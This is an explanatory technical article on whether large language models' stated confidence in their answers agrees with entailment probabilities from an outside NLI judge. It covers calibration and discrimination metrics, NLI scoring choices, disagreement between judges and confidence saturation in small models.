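# Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks entailment probabilities from an outside NLI judge

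## What are the two numbers being compared?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. When people use one to answer questions, some of its answers are wrong, and these often read as smoothly as the right ones. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model to state its confidence in each answer as a number, such as "85% sure". Another is to give the answer and a document to a different program, a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates how strongly the document supports the answer. Both methods give a number between 0 and 1, but whether the two numbers should agree depends on what each one measures.

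### Verbalised confidence

Verbalised confidence (V), or stated confidence, is the probability or confidence level that a model states in its output for a claim or answer. Researchers usually get it by asking the model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and uses a prompt that gives the question followed by "Please provide your best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%". One of the questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. If a model gives the correct answer, Michio Sugeno, and a confidence score of 85, V is 0.85.

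Researchers word the request for a model's confidence in many ways. *Shared Doubt* (2026) prompts the model, after it has answered, to give the probability that its answer is correct as a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a probability range 0.1 wide. For longer texts, *LoVeC* (2025) has the model put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, since a long answer can mix true and false claims. All these prompts are about whether a claim is correct, not whether a particular text supports it.

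V also differs from the probability that a model computes for its own words. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a claim with many possible paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so any one wording can have a low probability even when the claim is certain. The two numbers can also differ in practice. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared stated certainty with token probability for six models on five multiple-choice datasets. GPT-4 had the highest average rank correlation, 0.42, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation; the oldest GPT-3 model they tested was at about zero. Their study addresses a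 related but different question, because it compares a model with itself rather than with an outside judge.

The term "verbalized probability" comes from Lin and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on examples) to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem, such as 897 and then 61% for 952 − 55. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, obtained such numbers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude by prompting alone, and found that they were typically closer to the models' accuracy than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence, give near-maximum values more than 90% of the time.

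### Entailment probability

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so the label is contradiction. These examples come from the crowd worker instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which describes a collection of 570,152 labelled pairs that about 2,500 workers contributed to.

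Entailment here is a looser standard than logical proof. Workers were told to rely on the caption and what they knew about the world, so a hypothesis counts as entailed when an ordinary reader would take it to follow. Entailment also runs in only one direction. For example, "there are animals outdoors" does not entail "two dogs are running."

An NLI model trained on such pairs returns three probabilities that add up to 1. The entailment probability (E) is the one assigned to the label "entailment". For the dogs and the animals outdoors, a model might return 0.97 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, so E is 0.97. An E near zero can mean either that the premise leaves the matter open, as with the stick, or that the premise rules it out, as with the couch. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026), a fact-checking system that uses an NLI model as its external judge (a model other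 than the one that answered), keeps the contradiction score partly for this reason. Given several passages, it takes the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score separately. E is also only an estimate, and NLI models make errors, for instance on long documents.

### Why set one against the other?

An NLI judge is appealing mostly because it saves human work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that standard measures of the quality of a model's confidence need only two inputs per example: a confidence score and a judgement of whether the output is correct. The confidence score takes almost no work to obtain, but the correctness judgement can take a lot. Wei and colleagues had two people independently answer every question and kept only the questions on which they agreed. They then had a third person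 answer 1,000 of them as a check, and still estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Those were short questions chosen because each had a single indisputable answer. A page of free text may hold dozens of claims, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard even defining the two inputs for such text as an open problem.

A trained NLI model can score any claim against any document with no further human labour, so stated confidence would be much easier to check if E could replace the human judgement. The comparison also matters to engineers who want to remove doubtful claims from a generated answer, since they can use either number to do it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares entailment scores against a reference text with factuality scores that a prompted language model assigns to each claim. If the two ranked claims alike, engineers could use whichever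 was more convenient.

But which human judgement could E stand in for? That depends entirely on the text that goes in as the premise.

### What the premise decides

For the claim that Michio Sugeno received the Rosenblatt award in 2010, the premise might be a source document, such as an encyclopaedia article about him. E then estimates support (S), which is whether careful human readers would judge that the premise backs the claim. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for checking generated text against its source, uses NLI in this way, with the source as premise and the generated text as hypothesis. It counts a text as consistent only if all its factual content agrees with the source, whether or not that content is true.

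If the premise is a reference answer that people have already verified, whatever follows from it is right, so the same NLI model's E estimates correctness (T), which is whether the claim is true regardless of what any document contains. Tian and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both graded answers against references, but they used prompted language models rather than an NLI model. Using an NLI model this way saves less labour than it seems to, because somebody must first find and verify the reference answers.

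The premise can also be another answer that the same model gave to the same question. Two answers that entail each other mean the same thing, and counting how many of a model's repeated answers match in this way measures its sample consistency. Wei and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times, grouped the answers by matching strings, and found that accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses answer frequency as a training target in place of correctness labels, provided that the spread of the answers reflects the model's uncertainty about the correct one. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times is perfectly consistent but violates this condition. Sample consistency uses no evidence from outside the model, even when an outside program matches the answers. For a similar reason,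 Dixit and Pandey criticize methods that rely on disagreement between samples, and they check each candidate answer against retrieved passages instead.

The question is mainly whether V, the model's stated confidence, tracks an outside judge's probability that a source document entails the model's answer. Results that use reference answers or repeated samples in place of documents are only indirect evidence. For example, V could correlate strongly with sample consistency because both numbers come from the same model, and that correlation would not show how V relates to any document.

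### Support and truth

Support and truth are separate properties, and the table gives an example of each of their four combinations. The passage about *Inception* is a worked example from Dixit and Pandey, the news report comes from *TRUE*, and Wei and colleagues found the two conflicting websites when they checked the quality of their own questions.

| Premise | Claim | Supported? | True? | E from a good judge | V from a well-informed model |
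|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inception* is a 2010 film written and directed by Christopher Nolan | Nolan directed *Inception* | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| The same passage | Leonardo DiCaprio stars in *Inception* | No | Yes | Low | High |
| Of two websites with different dates for Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, one with a wrong date | Nixon retired on that date | Yes | No | High | Low or middling |
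| A news report that Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92 | She died aged 87 | No | No | Low | Low |

The DiCaprio case matters most for the comparison. The passage contains nothing about the cast, so a good judge puts nearly all its probability on "neutral" and E is close to 0. A model that has the film's cast right should report something like 0.99 when asked how likely the claim is to be correct. The two numbers are almost as far apart as possible, and neither is wrong. Lowering V to match E would turn a good answer into a bad one. Some earlier work on summaries separated unsupported text that is false from unsupported text that happens to be correct. *TRUE* deliberately treats both as inconsistent, which is reasonable for its purpose but makes its labels unusable as labels of truth.

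Unlike the truth of a claim, E depends on the premise. Many claims in VitaminC, a dataset that Dixit and Pandey use for training, come with two nearly identical evidence sentences, one supporting the claim and the other refuting it. Swapping the sentences should move E from one end of the scale to the other, but it should not change V if the model gave V without seeing either sentence.

Across many claims, how closely an accurate V and an accurate E agree depends on how often unsupported claims are true. Suppose a document supports 60 of 100 claims, and 57 of those 60 are true. Suppose 34 of the other 40 are also true, because the model drew on sound general knowledge. A perfect judge gives the 60 supported claims an E of 1 and the other 40 an E of 0. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in each group has an average V of 0.95 on the supported claims and 0.85 on the rest, a difference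 of only 0.10, while the judge's scores differ by 1. If instead only 4 of the 40 unsupported claims are true, as might happen with questions about an obscure report that is the only source on its subject, such a model's average V on those claims is 0.10. V and E then agree much more closely, although neither the judge nor the model has improved.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model states 75% confidence in many answers, about three quarters of them will be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks good claims above bad ones. Each has a common summary number, and a small invented example shows how they work.

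A model gives ten answers. It states 90% for five of them, and four of those are right; it states 60% for the other five, and two of those are right. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), one groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

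Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number of answers. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20 and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.15, whereas perfect calibration would give 0.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. There are six right answers and four wrong ones, giving 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the scores tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

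If the model instead states 80% wherever it stated 90%, and 40% wherever it stated 60%, the ECE falls to 0 and the AUROC stays at 0.71, because the order of the answers has not changed. If it states 60% for all ten, which is its overall accuracy, the ECE is again 0, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 and the stated confidence is useless for picking out errors. Tian and colleagues give the same warning about a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. In real data, too, two scores can have nearly the same AUROC but different ECEs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe, a simple readout of the model's internal state, on 3,020 outputs. The AUROC was 0.756 for the stated confidence and 0.758 for the probe, while the ECEs were 0.093 and 0.044.

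ECE and AUROC both require a yes-or-no label for every claim, which should be T when evaluating V and S when evaluating E. Comparing V directly with E involves no label, only two estimates of different things. An analyst can create a label by choosing a cut-off, such as calling a claim supported when E exceeds 0.6, and then compute ECE for V as usual. The result measures stated confidence against support rather than truth, so it counts the model's correct 0.99 on DiCaprio as overconfidence.

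## Is an entailment probability a sound yardstick?

A rule such as "supported when E exceeds 0.6" works only if 0.6 means about the same thing for every claim and every NLI model. Often it does not, partly because of how E is calculated.

### From raw scores to a probability

For each pair of premise and hypothesis, an NLI classifier first computes three raw scores, one per label. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For entailment this gives:

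E = exp(z₁ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + exp(z₃ / T)]

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and T is the temperature, a positive number that is 1 by default.

Suppose the logits are 4, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so E is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, their exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and E is 0.74. The label is "entailment" both times, and only the temperature differs. Engineers often adjust the temperature after training to bring a model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in some labelled sample, so two equally accurate classifiers can give quite different values of E for the same pair.

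Using only the order in which E ranks the claims does not fully remove the effect of temperature, because with three labels, unlike with two, a change of temperature can alter that order. Take one claim with logits 8, 6 and 0 and another with logits 3, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their E values are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second claim ranks higher. At a temperature of 2 they are 0.72 and 0.69, and the first ranks higher. The first claim has one strong rival label and the second has two weak ones, and a higher temperature raises the probability of weak rivals by the largest proportion. Only claims with fairly close E values will swap places like this, but even a rank correlation with V depends a little on a setting that is unrelated to either text.

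### Entailment, contradiction and silence

E also leaves out how the remaining probability is split between "neutral" and "contradiction". If C is the probability of contradiction, an analyst could use E alone, E − C, or E / (E + C). The table applies all three to two invented claims with the same E.

| | Mostly neutral claim | Mostly contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 0.05, 0.93, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |
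| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E − C | 0.03 | −0.85 |
| E / (E + C) | 0.71 | 0.05 |

As a measure of whether the premise supports the claim, E is correctly low in both cases. The other two scores distinguish a claim the premise does not address from one it contradicts. That difference matters more for truth than for support, since a reliable source that contradicts a claim is a reason to doubt it and a silent source usually is not. Stated confidence is also about truth, so V may well agree better with E − C than with E, but that would not mean V tracks support.

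The ratio gives the mostly neutral claim 0.71, which looks like moderate support, although the classifier found almost nothing in the premise that bears on the claim. The score depends only on how 0.05 compares with 0.02, and swapping those two small numbers would lower it to 0.29. One advantage of the ratio is that changing the temperature cannot reorder the claims, because the ratio depends only on the difference between two logits. E − C correctly keeps the neutral claim near zero, but it runs from −1 to 1 and is not a probability, so it can rank claims but cannot be compared directly with a stated 85%.

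*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores on long answers, though not E − C. Five language models wrote biographies of 500 people and collections of facts about 400 topics in science and geography. Each model also wrote ten further answers to every prompt. An NLI model estimated how strongly each of the ten entailed each claim in the original answer, and the average over the ten was the claim's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, judged which claims were true by comparing them with Wikipedia articles. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, including the result for V.

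| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| E / (E + C) | 0.68–0.79 | 0.65–0.70 |
| 1 − C | 0.63–0.73 | 0.62–0.66 |
| V | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, entailment probability (E) ranked true claims above false ones better than stated confidence (V) did, for every model on both sets. But the premises were the model's own answers, so E here measures how consistently the model's samples back a claim, not whether a source supports it. They also scored E and V against factuality labels, not against each other. A language model assigned those labels, though GPT-4o agreed with 89 to 92% of them when it regraded a sample of claims from four of the five models.

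The ranking of the scores may not carry over to source documents either. When a model answers the same question ten times and a claim appears in only one answer, its absence from the other nine suggests that the model made it up. A score that ignores the neutral probability misses this evidence. But when the premise is an encyclopaedia article, a claim may be absent only because the article is short.

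### A label is not a degree of support

Bowman and colleagues' dataset gives each sentence pair a single label, and a classifier is trained to put all its probability on that label. A hypothesis that restates the premise and one that is only a reasonable guess both have a target of 1 if they are labelled "entailment". If the trained classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the pairs with an E of 0.7 have that label. That percentage measures how often people choose the label, so it doesn't show that the premise gives each hypothesis 70% support or that each hypothesis is 70% likely to be true.

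In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) measured how much likelihood varies among pairs with the same label. They asked crowd workers to rate how likely the hypothesis was to be true given the premise, for 61,597 pairs from the same collection. Workers answered on a slider with extra resolution near 0% and 100%, and the final rating was the average of two or three responses. One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." Its five hypotheses were all labelled "neutral", but the workers put the probability that the man performs a song at 95% and the probability that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. They rated the other three at 84%, 15% and 14%. Pairs labelled "entailment" averaged 93%, neutral pairs 43% and contradictions 2%, and ratings varied widely among the neutral pairs.

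They then tested whether a model could recover these ratings. They trained BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, on about 500,000 pairs that had only labels, replacing each label with the average rating for that label. Its predictions bunched around the three averages and had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings on new pairs. Training instead on 55,517 individually rated pairs, about a ninth as many, raised the correlation to 0.63, and using both sets raised it to 0.66. For comparison, the averaged ratings of three further workers had a correlation of 0.70 with the original ratings on a separate set of pairs. The result for the model trained only on labels shows that a model learns little about gradations from examples that contain none, but 0.50 is not a measurement of E itself, because that model produced one number directly and did not use a three-way softmax.

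Newer fine-tuned models match human probability ratings more closely. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a statement given a text. The range from 0 to 1 was divided into equal bins, each with its own token. The model learned to spread probability over these tokens in a bell shape centred on the human rating. This spread preserves fine distinctions, because two ratings in the same bin still produce slightly different targets. The model's final estimate was the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. On the ratings that Chen and colleagues had collected, the fine-tuned models reached rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.81. An older fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, reached 0.71, and two large language models that were only prompted reached 0.63 and 0.70.

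The models' scores above the human reference figure of 0.73 do not show that they judge better than people, because the target is an average of a few people's ratings, and a model trained on tens of thousands of ratings can predict that average more closely than another small group of people can match it. The advantage also depends on familiar material. Wang and colleagues included a test on indirect replies to yes-or-no questions, where the task is to estimate how likely the reply is to mean yes. On this test, RoBERTa fell to 0.43 and the largest model fine-tuned on human ratings alone fell to 0.54, below both prompted models at 0.66 and 0.73. Adding machine-made training examples from harder datasets and training on ranking pairs of statements raised the fine-tuned model to 0.75.

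However, this kind of graded score partly reflects general knowledge rather than supporting evidence, because Chen and colleagues asked workers how likely a statement was to be true. Workers rated it 95% likely that a man at a microphone performs a song, although the premise never mentions a song. The claim about DiCaprio and *Inception* would probably get a high rating for the same reason. A judge trained on such ratings would probably agree with V more than an ordinary NLI classifier does. Both would reflect how plausible the claim is, so some of that agreement would have nothing to do with the document.

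### When readers disagree

For some pairs there is no single right value of S for a judge to estimate. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five people label each of 225 pairs from the Bowman collection and explain each choice. All five chose the same label for 105 pairs. They split four to one on 68 pairs and three to two on 39, and the other 13 drew all three labels. All the pairs had originally been labelled "neutral", where disagreement is more likely, so disagreement would probably be less common in an ordinary mix.

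Confidence fell only slightly when people disagreed, from an average of 5.4 on unanimous pairs to 4.7 on pairs that split three to two. The drop would probably have been larger if disagreement came mostly from doubt. It seems that people more often settled on different readings of the same sentence and were fairly sure of them. An E of 0.6 could then be a good estimate of the share of readers who would accept a claim as supported, even if no reader thought the support was partial.

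An NLI model's probabilities do not reliably match the share of people who choose each label. Riedler and colleagues gave 13 models that handle both text and images the same pairs that people had labeled, and computed a softmax over the logits for the three possible answers. Two of the models matched the human majority label on more than 90% of the text pairs, but the models' uncertainty tracked people's uncertainty only weakly.

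### How judges perform in use

The pairs in these studies are short sentences about everyday scenes. The documents people want to check are longer and more technical, and judge validity, meaning how closely a judge's scores follow human judgements of support, can be much lower on them. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, studied summaries of clinical trials written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small NLI model took the trial record as premise and each sentence of the summary as hypothesis, and each summary's score was its average E. One annotator rated 51 pairs of record and summary on six aspects of faithfulness. The rank correlation between average E and the overall human rating was 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53), so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to moderate.

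The judge did worst on unsupported claims, the most common fault in the summaries. Ratings for this fault averaged 1.55 on a scale where 3 is best, and their correlation with average E was −0.058. Williams suggests that a plausible invention can receive a high entailment score because it does not contradict the record. But a lack of contradiction means a high 1 − C, and a classifier that works as intended labels such a claim "neutral" and gives it a low E.

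Other explanations seem more likely. Averaging hides single faults. In a summary of eight sentences, one invented sentence with an E of 0 instead of 0.2 lowers the average by only 0.025. The averages were also very low, between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three models. The same annotator gave 2.29 for factual accuracy and 2.73 for the handling of statistics, so it seems unlikely that most of the sentences had no basis in the record. The judge may have been poor at recognising support when the premise was a structured record and the summary restated it in ordinary prose. The human ratings must also be quite noisy, since they came from one annotator using a three-point scale.

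Two judges can also give the same verdict on most citations but agree much less on which ones are unsupported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran three judges on 300 sentences with citations from systems that answer scientific questions. The judges were a DeBERTa model trained for NLI, GPT-4o with a prompt, and AttrScore, a three-billion-parameter model tuned to decide whether a cited passage supports a statement. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 83 to 92% of the citations, but their agreement on which citations to flag as unsupported was only 0.27 to 0.30.

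The base rate explains how both results can be correct. The judges rated most of the 300 citations as sound: AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o flagged 20 and DeBERTa flagged 53. The published percentages imply the following counts for AttrScore and GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4o: supported | GPT-4o: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore: supported | 272 | 15 |
| AttrScore: flagged | 8 | 5 |

The two judges agree on 277 of the 300 citations (92%), but they would have agreed on about 90% if each had flagged its own number of citations at random, because both flag so few. Agreement on flags leaves out the 272 citations that neither judge flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both judges, or (2 × 5) / (13 + 20), which is 0.30. Each judge accepted most of the citations that the other flagged.

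The judges appear to rank citations about equally well but differ widely in how readily they accept them. On 208 human-labelled scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, AttrScore had an AUROC of 0.88, GPT-4o 0.87 and DeBERTa 0.90. At their usual cut-offs, however, AttrScore accepted 90% of the claims that people had marked as supported, GPT-4o 46% and DeBERTa 25%. Across these three judges and two others, the share of citations judged unsupported in the same set of answers ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

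Different cut-offs cannot fully explain the judges' disagreement. If the three judges had ranked the 300 citations identically, a stricter judge would have flagged every citation that a more lenient one did. But only 9 of AttrScore's 13 flags were among DeBERTa's 53, and only 5 were among GPT-4o's 20. So the judges also rank the doubtful citations differently, and those are the citations for which someone would want to know whether the model's stated confidence was low. With so few flags, a study could find that V is low where E is low using one judge and find no such pattern using another.

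An analyst also cannot rely on a threshold set on one kind of material when judging another. Goo and colleagues set a threshold for AttrScore that caught 90% of mismatched citations when the wrong passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of SciFact claims that people had marked as unsupported, where the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim.

### Shortcuts

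Part of the reason may be that judges respond to features that usually accompany support, such as shared vocabulary. Passages that support a claim tend to repeat its words, but so do passages that refute it. In SciFact, word overlap was almost the same for both (0.064 and 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1). AttrScore gave supported claims an average score of 0.83 and refuted ones 0.50. But it gave the passages from elsewhere in the same paper only 0.20, although a passage that refutes a claim supports it even less than an irrelevant one does. The 0.50 and 0.20 averages come from different datasets, so topic may not be the only cause of the difference, but a judge that measured only support should not score refuted claims higher.

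Other shortcuts do not involve the premise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the Bowman collection to fit an assigned label, and their wording hints at that label. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone, its predictions still correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the model given both texts. A little of this correlation is legitimate, since some situations are more common than others whatever the premise describes. The model given both texts made mistakes of the same kind. For the premise that a race car sits in the pits, it gave a probability of 0.72 to the hypothesis that the car is going fast, which the workers had considered practically impossible. It seems to have relied on the usual association between race cars and speed rather than the car's location.

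These habits matter when comparing E with V, because a model's stated confidence depends on a claim's wording and general plausibility. To the extent that E depends on them too, the two numbers can move together even if neither reflects the document.

Long premises cause errors in the opposite direction. Many NLI models accept only a limited amount of text, and if the software cuts off the end of a document, a claim whose support is there looks unsupported. Goo and colleagues found that keeping only the first part of each passage made the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times higher. They avoided this by moving a window of 600 characters along the passage in steps of 300 and accepting the citation if any window supported it. However, each additional window adds another chance of a false match. How passages are chosen and combined also affects the comparison with V.

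### Small classifiers and large language models as judges

Most of the NLI judges described so far are cross-encoders, fairly small models that process the premise and hypothesis together in one pass and return a probability for each label. The main alternative is to prompt a large language model to decide whether the text supports the claim. Large models are trained on far more text and handle long passages more easily, which are reasons to expect them to be clearly better judges.

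The evidence is mixed. On SciFact, DeBERTa and GPT-4o were about equally good at ranking claims. At their usual cut-offs, GPT-4o recognised nearly twice as many of the supported claims as DeBERTa, but wrongly accepted 8% of the unsupported ones, compared with 3% for DeBERTa. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the RoBERTa cross-encoder slightly outperformed both prompted models on everyday captions, which it had trained on, but fell far behind them on indirect replies. A small classifier seems a reasonable choice when the claims resemble its training data, but riskier otherwise.

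The small classifier is cheaper and more repeatable. It runs on an ordinary machine and gives the same number every time, whereas Goo and colleagues had to store GPT-4o's verdicts because the service could return different ones on another day. A large model's training can also make it a worse judge of whether a passage supports a claim. Given the passage on *Inception* and a claim about DiCaprio, it may draw on its training data about the film instead of the passage and call the claim supported. The model that made the claim probably learned about the cast from much the same sources, so the two models would agree about DiCaprio even without a passage.

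## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

Stated confidence (V) is an imperfect measurement too. Its most obvious fault is that many models use very little of the scale.

### Nearly the same number every time

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests) with three to nine billion parameters. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, although most of the models answered only 59 to 76% of the questions correctly. This crowding of scores at one value is called saturation, and rescaling the scores later cannot separate answers that received the same number.

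Cacioli then applied a validity screen, a procedure adapted from clinical questionnaires that checks whether scores are informative enough to analyse. It treats any confidence of 50 or more as high. A model fails if more than 95% of its ratings are on the same side of 50, or if it clearly gives high confidence to nearly all its wrong answers. All seven models failed, and two never gave a confidence below 50 across more than 500 answers.

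The test is strict because it cuts at 50. A model that stated 95 for every right answer and 70 for every wrong one would separate them perfectly and still fail. But stated confidence varied little above 50 too, since six of the seven models stated 95 or more for over 87% of their answers. Replacing the number with a choice of ten phrases did not help. Five of the models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the new prompt interfered with answering.

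Rounding reduces the variety further. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, none newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. The models typically gave confidence values above 80, in multiples of five. With so few values, many answers tie, which limits how strongly V can correlate with an entailment probability (E).

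Saturation hurts calibration most on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with about three to eight billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. The models answered 16 to 29% correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, for example, answered 16% correctly, with an average stated confidence of about 94%. All five models remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

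On four easier benchmarks, V was often about as well calibrated as the models' token probabilities, and sometimes better. But a number that hardly varies looks well calibrated whenever accuracy happens to be close to it, so this result does not show that the models judged their answers better on those benchmarks.

Models sometimes give no readable confidence. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave one in fewer than 5% of its responses on three of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five benchmarks. Leaving out the unreadable responses can bias a comparison, because they are not a random sample. In Cacioli's tests, the confidence was unreadable for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones.

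The models in these two 2026 studies are small enough to run on one graphics card, but larger models can saturate too. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of exactly 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look better for two models closer to the current frontier. On 99 usable trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash had expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.05 and 0.03. But both models answered more than 90% correctly, so stating 90% confidence for every answer would also have given a low ECE.

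### Rewording the request, changing the answer

A useful confidence score should stay the same when only the wording of the request changes, and it should usually change when the answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 11 models, including GPT-4o and others with 7 to 123 billion parameters. The first test compared V across ten versions of the instructions, with changes such as "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", wherever the answers had the same meaning. V barely changed, with a standard deviation across the versions that averaged about 0.01 on science questions from the SciQ dataset and 0.02 on factual questions from PopQA.

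Meyer and colleagues found larger changes when they kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence. In one version, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so an engineer who discarded answers below that threshold would keep a somewhat different set under each wording. The two results are compatible, since a new way of asking for confidence is a bigger change than a new way of asking for an answer. Saturation also makes V look steady, because a model that always states 95% will do so under any wording.

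For the second test, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the models' stated confidence in the most common answer with that in the rarest. After they allowed for the spread among answers with the same meaning, the difference averaged 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. They also asked the models whether each answer was true and used the token probability of "True" as the score. That score differed by 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA, so the token probabilities distinguished between answers much better than the stated confidence did.

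A small difference is sometimes right, since two wrong answers can warrant equally low confidence. But V was far too high on PopQA, with an average ECE of 0.61, so the models must often have given high confidence to answers that could not both be true.

V can score well on a test set without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on each question's difficulty, so every answer to a question got the same value. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, because right answers are more common on easy questions. E must depend on the answer, so replacing one name with another can take it from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while V may hardly change.

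### Correctness, commitment or learned phrasing?

Prompts usually ask a model for the probability that its answer is correct, but Kumaran argues that the number it gives mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to that answer. He tested this on eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence without being told what would follow. In the second stage, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which meant showing the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know."

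Kumaran measured how well a model's stated confidence (V) separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For the probability of the chosen option's token, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

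V could predict the decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever V is below 60%. V then predicts the decision perfectly but predicts correctness less well, because some answers with a V of 80% are wrong. Kumaran therefore took four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, and removed from V the part that token probability could account for. When V came from a scale of ten phrases, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

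That is good evidence against V being the same signal as token probability with random noise added, but V could still be a systematically mistaken estimate of correctness. For example, a model might overestimate how strongly a familiar name indicates a right answer. Familiar names would then raise both V and the chance of committing without raising accuracy, and the results would look the same. Under either explanation, part of V is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and there is no obvious reason for a source document to support an answer more strongly when that part is high.

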